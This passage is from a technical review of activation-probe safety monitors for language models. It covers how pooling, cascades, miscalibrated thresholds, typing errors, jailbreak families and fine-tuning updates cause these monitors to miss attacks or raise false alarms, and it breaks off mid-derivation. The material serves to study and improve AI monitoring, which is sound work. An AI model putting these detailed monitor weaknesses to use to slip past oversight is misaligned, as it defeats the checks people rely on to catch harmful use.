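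The exact miss rates for long attacks are uncertain. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1 in 231, which suggests that the test used 231 attacks, although an appendix lists 1,718. With 231 attacks, a rate of 3.0% would mean 7 misses, which is compatible with a true rate between 1.5% and 6.1%.

The error rates also depend on how heavily the developer weights each type of error. When Kramár and colleagues reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, the maximum of rolling means missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, and false positives on long benign inputs fell from 1.2% to 0.4%.

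Google now runs such probes on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues do not report error rates from live use. The figures above therefore come from constructed inputs, not from the long prompts that users send.

### Sending middling scores to a larger model

A developer who finds no good single threshold can use two. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the monitor allows any input that scores at or below the lower threshold and flags any that scores at or above the upper one. It sends inputs that score between the two to a language model, which reads the text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

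To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every input to the language model. They then use the probe alone to classify the inputs with the lowest and highest scores, adding one group at a time from whichever end adds less error per call saved. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The accuracy advantage is also uncertain, because the error bars are wide and the researchers traced the curve of cost against error on test data.

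How much a cascade helps with weak signals depends on its lower threshold. In the theory section's example, a single threshold catches 75% of harmful cases. A cascade with thresholds at 1.5 and 3.5 standard deviations above the benign mean would send 6.7% of benign cases to its second stage, a language model. If the language model makes no mistakes, the cascade catches 93% of harmful cases. When the signal falls to half its strength, the single threshold catches 20% and the cascade at most 50%, because the other half of harmful cases score below 1.5 and never reach the language model.

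Pooling can put a diluted passage in that lower group no matter how good the second stage is. With mean pooling over 1,000 tokens, the passage in the worked example scores −1.84, close to the benign average of −2. Setting the lower threshold low enough to catch it reliably would also send a large share of benign inputs to the second stage.

With maximum pooling, the scores of benign inputs rise with length, so more long inputs enter the middle band and add to the second stage's workload. As length increases further, some pass the upper threshold, and the monitor flags them without sending them to the second stage.

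The larger model can miss diluted passages too. Used alone on the long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13% and the cheaper Flash-Lite 55%. Flash-Lite's false-positive rates on long benign inputs were all below 1%, so, like the mean and attention probes, it failed mostly by missing attacks rather than by raising false alarms.

### Requiring several windows to agree

Benign text about a dangerous subject can contain a few tokens with very high scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop such spikes from triggering alarms. Its probes look for requests about biological and chemical weapons in conversations that average about 3,000 tokens.

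At each token, the probe first averages scores over a window of the last 16 tokens. An earlier method trained on these windows with weights that favoured the highest-scoring one. He et al. instead average the eight highest windows during training, so a benign example contributes to the loss unless all eight are low. They also penalise wide variation among the window scores in a benign example, but not in a harmful one, because real evidence of harm may occur in separate places.

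On the biological test sets with Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose from 97.4% to 98.2%, while detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.6 percentage points. He et al. set the threshold separately on each benign test set, so the gain shows better separation between benign and harmful text. It does not show that a threshold set in advance would keep its false-positive rate.

The agreement rule is less strict than it sounds, because a single extreme token can raise all eight of the highest windows by the same amount. The windows advance one token at a time, so each token is in up to 16 of them. Most of the improvement came from averaging the eight windows. On the biological tests, the area under the ROC curve was 65.4% with the earlier method, 78.8% with the eight-window average and 82.2% when the penalty was added. He and colleagues measured this area on a logarithmic scale, which gives more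 weight to low false-positive rates.

Requiring more windows to agree eventually dilutes the signal again. Results improved when He and colleagues raised the number of windows from four to eight but worsened at sixteen, probably because the average began to include windows with little evidence.

Agreement between windows also happens only in training. In use, the probe smooths the running score by giving each new window a weight of 10%. This suppresses brief spikes, but a longer benign conversation still has more chances to reach the threshold. He and colleagues acknowledge that the probes perform worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where benign text can produce sustained high scores. The probes also flagged harmless strategy questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. In both cases neighbouring tokens all score high, so averaging over windows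 does not help.

The method had less of an advantage on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets, where inputs average about 300 tokens. Simpler rules such as the mean did better on several. Shorter inputs may leave less for the method to improve, but He and colleagues point out that these datasets also cover different topics and use looser definitions of harm.

### A monitor that carries information forward

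The rules so far combine token scores in a fixed way or within a short window. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to learn which information to keep from earlier tokens. It reads activations from one layer of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. After each token, the probe updates a summary of 128 numbers and computes a new score from it. The probe can learn to keep an earlier warning in this summary, so a run of benign tokens need not dilute it.

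The researchers divided conversations into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and had a language model label each one. They trained the monitor on about a million labelled chunks. A chunk's score is the highest score of any token in it, and the monitor flags a conversation if any chunk's score reaches the threshold.

Benign scores are distributed differently for user requests and the model's own work, so each has its own threshold. Alfano and colleagues first set both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate per chunk, then adjusted them together until the monitor flagged at most 1% or 5% of benign validation conversations. Setting the final thresholds on whole conversations accounts for how false alarms accumulate over many chunks, but only for the lengths in the validation data. Half of those conversations were longer than about 19,000 tokens, and the longest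 had 221,000.

On held-out conversations from the same sources, the threshold transferred well. The 5% setting flagged 5.4% of benign conversations and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and the 1% setting flagged 0.98% and caught 65.0%. At the 5% setting, a probe without memory caught 83.3% of harmful chunks. An attention probe that pooled over everything so far caught 88.4% but flagged 16.7% of benign chunks, compared with 10.8% for the probe with memory.

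Memory may cause false alarms. The monitor flagged 21% of chunks labeled benign in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of chunks in wholly benign conversations. The probe's score may stay high after the harmful part has ended, or the labels may have been wrong. When Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm.

The kind of label also affects what a monitor learns about a long conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes on either chunk labels or a single label per conversation, and compared them using a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance. In one comparison, the probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better than the chunk-trained probe at identifying harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at identifying harmful requests (0.641 against 0.900).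 A high score at one point in a long input therefore doesn't always mean that the harm is there.

### What changes along with length

Alfano and colleagues also ran the monitor, with its thresholds fixed, on 3,217 benign coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. The 5% setting flagged 0.56% of them, about 18 sessions. Ordinary coding is much less like a cyberattack than the benign validation conversations were, and this difference outweighed any increase in false alarms from length. With so few flagged sessions, a comparison of false-alarm rates between short and long sessions is imprecise.

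Detection showed the opposite trend. In the synthetic conversations, all the probes and language-model classifiers became worse at separating harmful chunks from benign ones as the amount of preceding text grew. Only 29 conversations had harmful or benign chunks after 128,000 tokens, and Alfano and colleagues caution that the content also differed with length. A harmful step from late in a long task might be harder to recognise even with no text before it.

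The Gemini tests come closer to isolating length, because the long benign inputs contain requests from the short benign test set. But the added material is all source code, so format changes along with length, and the long attacks start from different requests than the short ones. Gemini also chose repositories related to each request, so the code around an attack may be more about security than the code around a benign request. A probe that takes the highest window could then respond to the code instead of the request, which could make the windowed probes look better than they are. This would not explain why the mean missed 99% of long attacks.

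Topic alone can cause the same kind of false alarm as length. The moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 13.6% of benign inputs nearly a million tokens long.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, used a cleaner design, although they tested language models that read text, not probes. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added benign sentences from the same dataset, up to 200 sentences in total. They drew the sentences at random and repeated each setting 128 times, so topic and format stayed the same on average. As the benign text grew, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked out were benign. The models' estimates of the number of harmful sentences stayed close to the truth, so the added text mainly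 made them worse at identifying which sentences were harmful.

The same design would work for a probe with a fixed threshold. Recording the token scores as well as the pooled score would separate two possible causes of a drop in the pooled score. If the harmful tokens kept their scores, the pooling rule would be responsible, and a developer could change it without retraining the probe's direction. If their scores fell too, the surrounding text would have changed the activations, and no pooling rule could fully compensate.

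## Real traffic: harmless inputs that score higher than the calibration set

Harmless text can score high because of its subject or wording as well as its length. If an operator sets the threshold using mild examples and real users write about harsher subjects, the false alarm rate exceeds the target even though neither the monitor nor the monitored model has changed.

In the theory section's example, benign scores follow N(0,1) and a threshold of 2.326 gives 1% false positives. If 10% of real users ask harmless questions about fraud or computer security, and those questions score 2 points higher, the monitor flags 37% of them and 1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is then 4.6%, and about 80% of the false positives come from that 10% of users.

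### Calibrating on curated prompts

The jailbreak study *Beyond AUROC* measured this effect for four detectors that use a model's internals. A linear probe, HiddenDetect and MTK use activations, while GradSafe uses gradients. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, and MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. The study also included a baseline, windowed perplexity, which measures only how improbable the text is. It tested all five on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with twelve families of attack.

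Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that real people sent to chatbots. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. If scores are roughly normal and equally spread in both datasets, the ToxicChat prompts scored on average 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations higher than the Dolly prompts. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5% of prompts.

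A threshold based on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but chance alone would rarely produce a false-alarm rate above about 9%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs exceeded that rate. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, so the size of the calibration set was not the main problem. Disguised attacks among the prompts labeled harmless don't seem to explain the result either, because removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little. But WildChat's harmless labels came from an automatic process, so some of the prompts counted as false alarms may have been harmful.

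For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause was that their harmless reference examples included other Dolly prompts. This made Dolly prompts score unusually low, which lowered the threshold. Holding the calibration examples out of training may not prevent this if both sets come from the same source. The shared source can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with every model.

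### What the correct threshold costs

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table shows the results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Model | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | WildChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
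|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

On Llama-2, the probe caught 95.4% of attacks only at a threshold that would flag 19,800 of every 100,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts. Recalibrating the threshold, without changing the probe, would reduce that to about 4,000. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 36.3% of attacks, and no internal detector on any model averaged more than 41.6%.

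Any monitor catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Across 15 models, monitors that read activations from the better of two places then caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32%.

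The drop from 95.4% to 70.5% may overstate how much recalibration reduces detection in practice. The harmless prompts changed from curated to real, but the attack prompts stayed the same. If something about the way real people write raises the scores of their harmless prompts, it may also raise the scores of their harmful ones, and recalibration would then reduce detection less. The MTK results on Llama-2 after recalibration are weak evidence for this. MTK caught 96% of IJP, a family of jailbreaks collected in the wild, compared with an average of 57% over all twelve families. But IJP had only 80 prompts, and it may be easy to detect for other reasons.

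### From 11% to 100% of one attack family

On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate for a family of prompts labelled SAA depended almost entirely on the exact threshold. MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On a test set of 500 harmless prompts, the two thresholds differ by only 11 false alarms.

The AUROC for SAA was 0.942. If the scores for the SAA and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, detection would be about 73% at the first threshold and 79% at the second. The real SAA scores must have been bunched together. If every SAA prompt had the same score, and 94% of harmless prompts scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.94. Detection would then jump from 0% to 100% as the false-positive rate passed 6%, which is close to what happened.

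By the same reasoning, about 8% of harmless prompts probably score higher than a typical SAA prompt on Llama-3, where the AUROC is 0.918. MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts at the recalibrated threshold.

The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which could explain the bunching. The researchers therefore applied the attack to 850 different requests, and MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, compared with 93.5% of the same requests without the attack's added text. The attack thus moved the scores of requests MTK would normally catch to just below the threshold.

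Detection of such a family depends heavily on which prompts happen to be sampled for calibration. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts can easily have a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%. If two operators sampled the same traffic, one could catch nearly all of these attacks and the other almost none.

### Thresholds that turn out too strict

Real traffic can also score lower than the calibration set, as Alfano and colleagues found with ordinary coding sessions. The threshold they set for a 1% false positive rate flagged only 0.09% of those sessions but 2% of harmless cybersecurity requests, about a twentyfold difference.

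A threshold that is too strict misses attacks unnecessarily. For example, a company whose customers only write code could use the looser 5% setting and still keep false alarms below 1%.

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) saw smaller shifts in both directions in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. Their probe flags tokens where a model may be reciting its training data, so a second step can correct the activation. They set the threshold to flag 10% of tokens in text from the Pile, a large training corpus, and kept it fixed.

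| Text | Tokens flagged |
|---|---|
| Other text from the Pile | 10.1% |
| UltraChat instructions | 12.7% |
| Long passages | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 5.7% |
| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

Nobody labelled which tokens the model was reciting, so these are alarm rates, not false-positive rates. Some of the variation could reflect real differences in how much the model recites in each kind of text.

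The shifts look modest partly because the target was a loose 10%. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest rates correspond to scores rising by 0.14 standard deviations and falling by 0.49. With a 1% target, the same shifts would produce rates of 1.4% and 0.24%, so the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest would grow from about three to six.

### Legitimate work on dangerous subjects

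Some harmless requests share nearly all their content with harmful ones. A security analyst conducting an authorised investigation may ask how a malicious program works, while someone else may ask how to adapt it for use. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 such pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar form. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all by hand.

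Schwarz trained a probe on each of five models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests, without targeting a false-positive rate, and then kept it fixed.

On broad test data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999, and they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous. On the 70 pairs in the main test, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 for the Llama probe). XSTest is meant to be a hard test, but the low false-positive rate on it did not predict the high rate on these pairs.

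Schwarz also chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and applied it to the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%. This is about as well as any threshold could do. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.701 imply minimum average errors of 22% and 35%. At a 5% false-positive rate on legitimate requests, the same formulas suggest that the probes would catch only about 45% of the harmful requests in the best case and 18% in the worst.

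More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data made different errors, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on the matched pairs worked much better. On three of the models, the AUROC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98 and the average error was 4% to 11%, so the activations did contain information that separates harmful from legitimate requests. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on the pairs, so the wording of these requests also contained clues that real users might not provide.

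Schwarz set criteria in advance for an "entanglement wall", which required evidence of substantial error even after recalibration. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results. The pairs are synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the 69% to 99% range is not an estimate of false alarms in ordinary traffic. The range is more relevant to a product for security analysts or content moderators, who ask such questions every day.

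### Unfamiliar formats and typing errors

A harmless input can also score high because its format is new to the probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) collected 168,440 harmless and malicious prompts from 29 sources. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B using all but one of the sources, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every source. They always set the threshold at a probability of 50%.

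The probe flagged only 0.2% of Dolly prompts, but 25.5% of the Enron company's emails, 92.7% of the prompts in xLAM and 99.6% of those in APIGen-MT. The last two contain ordinary requests for a model to use software tools. A developer who tested the probe on Dolly would expect almost no false alarms, then find that it blocked nearly every request to a tool-using assistant. The probe may have associated the tool-use format with attacks, because several of the malicious training sources consist of attacks on tool-using assistants.

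Combining tokens with attention or MultiMax pooling lowered the probe's flag rate on xLAM prompts to under 1%, but the probe still flagged about 97% of APIGen-MT prompts.

Seven sources contained both harmless and malicious prompts, so David and colleagues could also measure detection with a threshold reset for each source. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear probe detected an average of 38.9% of the malicious prompts, compared with 97.4% when training and test prompts came from the same sources. Most of the drop in detection therefore remained after the threshold was reset.

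David and colleagues mainly studied typing errors. They changed an average of 3.3 characters per prompt, for example by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or a question mark with a full stop. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The researchers had reset the threshold for the altered prompts, so the 12-point drop comes from poorer separation between the two classes, which recalibration can't fix.

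With the original threshold, false alarms would probably have risen too. The typing errors slightly raised the average score of harmless prompts and lowered that of malicious ones. Most scores barely moved, but a minority moved a long way. The activations changed direction by 43 to 56 degrees at the mistyped token, but their length stayed almost the same, so normalising it would not have helped.

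This probe read only the last token of the user's message, and the effect of a typing error fades within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained the probe to read the activation at the end of that text. Detection on the mistyped prompts rose to 98.7%. Training the original probe on mistyped examples instead raised detection to 93.8%.

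### What new calibration data can repair

An operator can restore the intended average false-positive rate by setting the threshold on harmless prompts sampled from real traffic, as long as later traffic resembles the sample. Finite-sample guarantees require the same condition. Even real traffic from a different service can work better than curated text. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

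Even when the average false positive rate is on target, the rate can differ greatly between users. In the example with the fraud and security questions, a threshold of about 3.3 would bring the overall false positive rate back to 1%. But the monitor would still flag nearly 10% of those questions and almost no other harmless inputs, and detection of harmful requests would fall from 75% to 38%. Separate thresholds for the two groups would equalize the false positive rates, provided that the operator could tell the groups apart and attackers could not pose as members of the group with the higher threshold.

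Changing the threshold can't fix a monitor that scores some harmless inputs above harmful ones. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports probes that missed many harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and also flagged harmless XSTest prompts. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the attacks but cause more false alarms. Such a monitor needs different training data, activations read from a different place, or a second check.

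New training data meant to fix one missed attack can make a monitor miss others. In the jailbreak study, researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples that resembled SAA, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of a missed attack therefore has to retest all the other attacks.

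### Topic and signal strength

A harmless prompt may score high because the model recognises a dangerous subject, or because the probe responds to a feature unrelated to harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on an early layer that separated two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from harmless requests (0.643). A probe on a middle layer of the same model detected harm much better (0.933), but it also separated the two harmless collections (0.792). This second probe flagged 1.8% of its calibration text and 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark.

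The form of a prompt can have a similar effect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) rewrote malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure. The activations for the rewritten prompts clustered with those for the originals.

Studies of harmless traffic also do not show how the monitor scores harmful requests on the same subjects. In the fraud and security example, harmless questions score 2 points higher than usual, so a separate threshold for that group would be 4.326. If harmful requests in the group also score 2 points higher, they average 5, and the monitor still catches 75% of them. If they still average 3, it catches only 9%. The harmless scores are identical in both cases, so the operator needs harmful examples from the same group to find out which is true.

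In Schwarz's matched pairs, the AUROCs imply a gap of only 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests, compared with roughly 4 on the broad test data. This suggests that much of the apparent signal in the broad data came from the subject of the requests, and a much smaller part from harmful intent. The pairs do not show how the score changes as intent becomes weaker or stronger, because each pair has only one harmful version. A direct test would add milder and more serious versions of each harmful request while keeping the topic and wording as similar as possible.

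## Model updates: the same prompts read through changed activations

In studies of real traffic, the prompts vary while the model stays the same, which makes it hard to tell why a harmless prompt scores high. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same prompts, with the same labels, through a model before and after an update. Any change in a prompt's score then comes from the model.

This works well for a monitor that detects harmful requests, because a request is equally harmful whichever model receives it. It works less well for a monitor of the model's own state. If an update makes a model more deceptive, higher deception scores on the same prompts may be correct. Nearly all the experiments below therefore concern properties of the prompt.

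### Rounding errors as a baseline

Activations can change even when the weights don't. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the batch size and the number format to measure the effect on 768 probes, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

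At the last token of the prompt, these changes moved a probe's accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points and altered 0.076% of verdicts. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

The share of changed verdicts rose to 2.8% at the twentieth generated token, mainly because the text from the two runs had often diverged by then. Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen next, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Among examples where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it had not. Researchers who compare two versions of a model on generated answers should therefore give both versions the same stored text.

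Verdicts changed about equally often in each direction. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate by at most 0.34 percentage points. Khatri's probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam text messages, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be affected more. In a reassuring check, Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral 7B weights on two types of graphics processor, and the false-positive rate of a safety probe at a 1% threshold changed by at most 0.3% of its value at any layer.

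Khatri did find one complete failure. Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold and became "not a number", which never exceeds a threshold.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of ranking

Updates that change the weights can do far more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and froze them. Each probe detected either harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. Duan then ran the same test prompts through 21 updated versions of the models and scored them with the frozen probes. With six layers and five probes per layer for each of the four tasks, this gave 2,520 test cells.

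Some of the updates were quantisations. The others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the original weights. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
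|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage came from the change in weights, not from how the model was served. Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because it is designed to preserve what a model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

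The 1,680 fine-tuned cells are not fully independent, because they all come from eight trained adapters and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data. The rates could be quite different for another model or adapter.

The damage also depended on the task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. This may be partly because Duan had trained some of the adapters to remove personal information from text, which would change how the model represents it.

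The updated activations usually still contained the signal. In 42 cells, Duan retrained the probe on them and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the loss came mainly from the old probe's direction.

In a second test, which needed no labels, Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ to its old counterpart. The frozen probe then scored Ah′ instead of h′. This realignment repaired all 111 damaged cells in a grid of 216. The standard was lenient, since Duan counted a cell as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The personal-information probes did much better than that, with an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the correct pairing mattered.

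Detection fell more than AUROC. The median AUROC fell by 0.024 for the harmful-request probes and 0.014 for the high-stakes probes, while median detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 and 12 percentage points, respectively. The detection figures are imprecise because a test set with about 150 benign prompts allows only one or two false positives at that rate.

A direction can also rotate substantially without much harm to a probe's ranking of prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to chat versions of those models and to versions trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC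 on the original prompt set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% they would have kept if rotation had been the only change. Part of the rotation was towards directions in which the prompts varied little, so that part barely affected the scores.

In the theory section's example, keeping 86% of the signal would lower AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.966, but it would lower the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 75% to 60%. Tsatsos evaluated the probes by AUROC, so the results do not show that a developer could also keep the old threshold.

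### A stable ranking with a misplaced threshold

Shire and Kim measured how often a fixed threshold flags benign prompts after an update, which Duan did not record. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts on one version of an open model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to a later version. They tested 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of these updates on two datasets, which gave 18 main results.

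The table shows seven of them. The ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | False-positive ratio | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
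| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.1 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so Duan's criteria would not have identified a problem in any cell.

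The false-positive rate rose most in Mistral 7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is a little higher than these two rates imply because Shire and Kim averaged it over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) The monitor also caught twice as many harmful prompts, but only because it flagged more prompts overall.

The update from v0.1 to v0.2 of Mistral's chat model had the opposite effect. False positives fell from about 60 to about 3 in 6,000 benign prompts (0.055 times the former rate), and the detection rate fell by half. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a downward shift of about one standard deviation for both benign prompts and those the monitor should flag would produce both changes.

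Such a shift reduces detection by a larger proportion when the signal is weak. In the theory section's example, it halves detection for a signal of strength 3 but cuts it from 20% to 3% for a signal of strength 1.5.

### How firm the 18 results are

False positives at least doubled in eight of the first nine cells, which were mainly updates from a base model to a chat model. The other nine cells were later releases and individual training steps, and only three had a change that large. In the last two training steps of both OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, the ratio stayed between 0.78 and 1.06. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous study with a similar result, in which updates to base models moved a 5% threshold more than updates to models that had already been through later training did.

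The kind of update may not fully explain the difference. For the first nine cells, Shire and Kim gave the chat models raw text, without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. For the other nine, they gave the chat models that formatting and averaged activations over the user's message. When they read only the last position instead, no false-positive rate in this group doubled, and two rates that had not halved before now did. They also reselected the layer for that test, so the reading position may not fully explain the change. A developer can't assume that a result from one probe design will apply to another.

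Chance also makes two- or threefold changes hard to interpret. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts depends on about ten of them, so it would often miss its target even without an update. Shire and Kim tested whether each frozen threshold missed its target by more than chance would explain. On one of the two datasets, it clearly did for only two of seven updates at the 1% target. At a 5% target, where the threshold depends on about 50 prompts, it did for six of the seven.

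The ratios were smaller at the looser 5% target, as expected from the calculations in the theory section. Mistral's increase was 17-fold at 1% and 5-fold at 5%. The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 cells at 1%, but in only 6 at 5%.

Some users can get many more false positives even when the average rate changes little. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the average false-positive rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often.

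### Deriving the two-moment model

Shire and Kim used a model based only on the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores to test whether real updates mostly shift and rescale those scores.

Suppose an update turns each benign score s into as + b, where a is positive. If the old scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the new ones have mean aμ₀ + b and standard deviation aσ₀. Setting these equal to the measured values after the update, μ₁ and σ₁, gives a = σ₁/σ₀ and b = μ₁ − aμ₀. The predicted new score is therefore

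s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Each prompt stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. A prompt reaches the fixed threshold T after the update if its old score was at least

T* = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of old benign scores at or above T*. This calculation doesn't require those scores to be normally distributed.

As a small example, take 1,000 benign prompts with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.326, which ten of them exceed. After an update, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2. A prompt that scored 1 now scores 0.6 + 1 × 1.2 = 1.8, still below the threshold. The lowest old score that now reaches it is

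T* = (2.326 − 0.6) / 1.2 = 1.438

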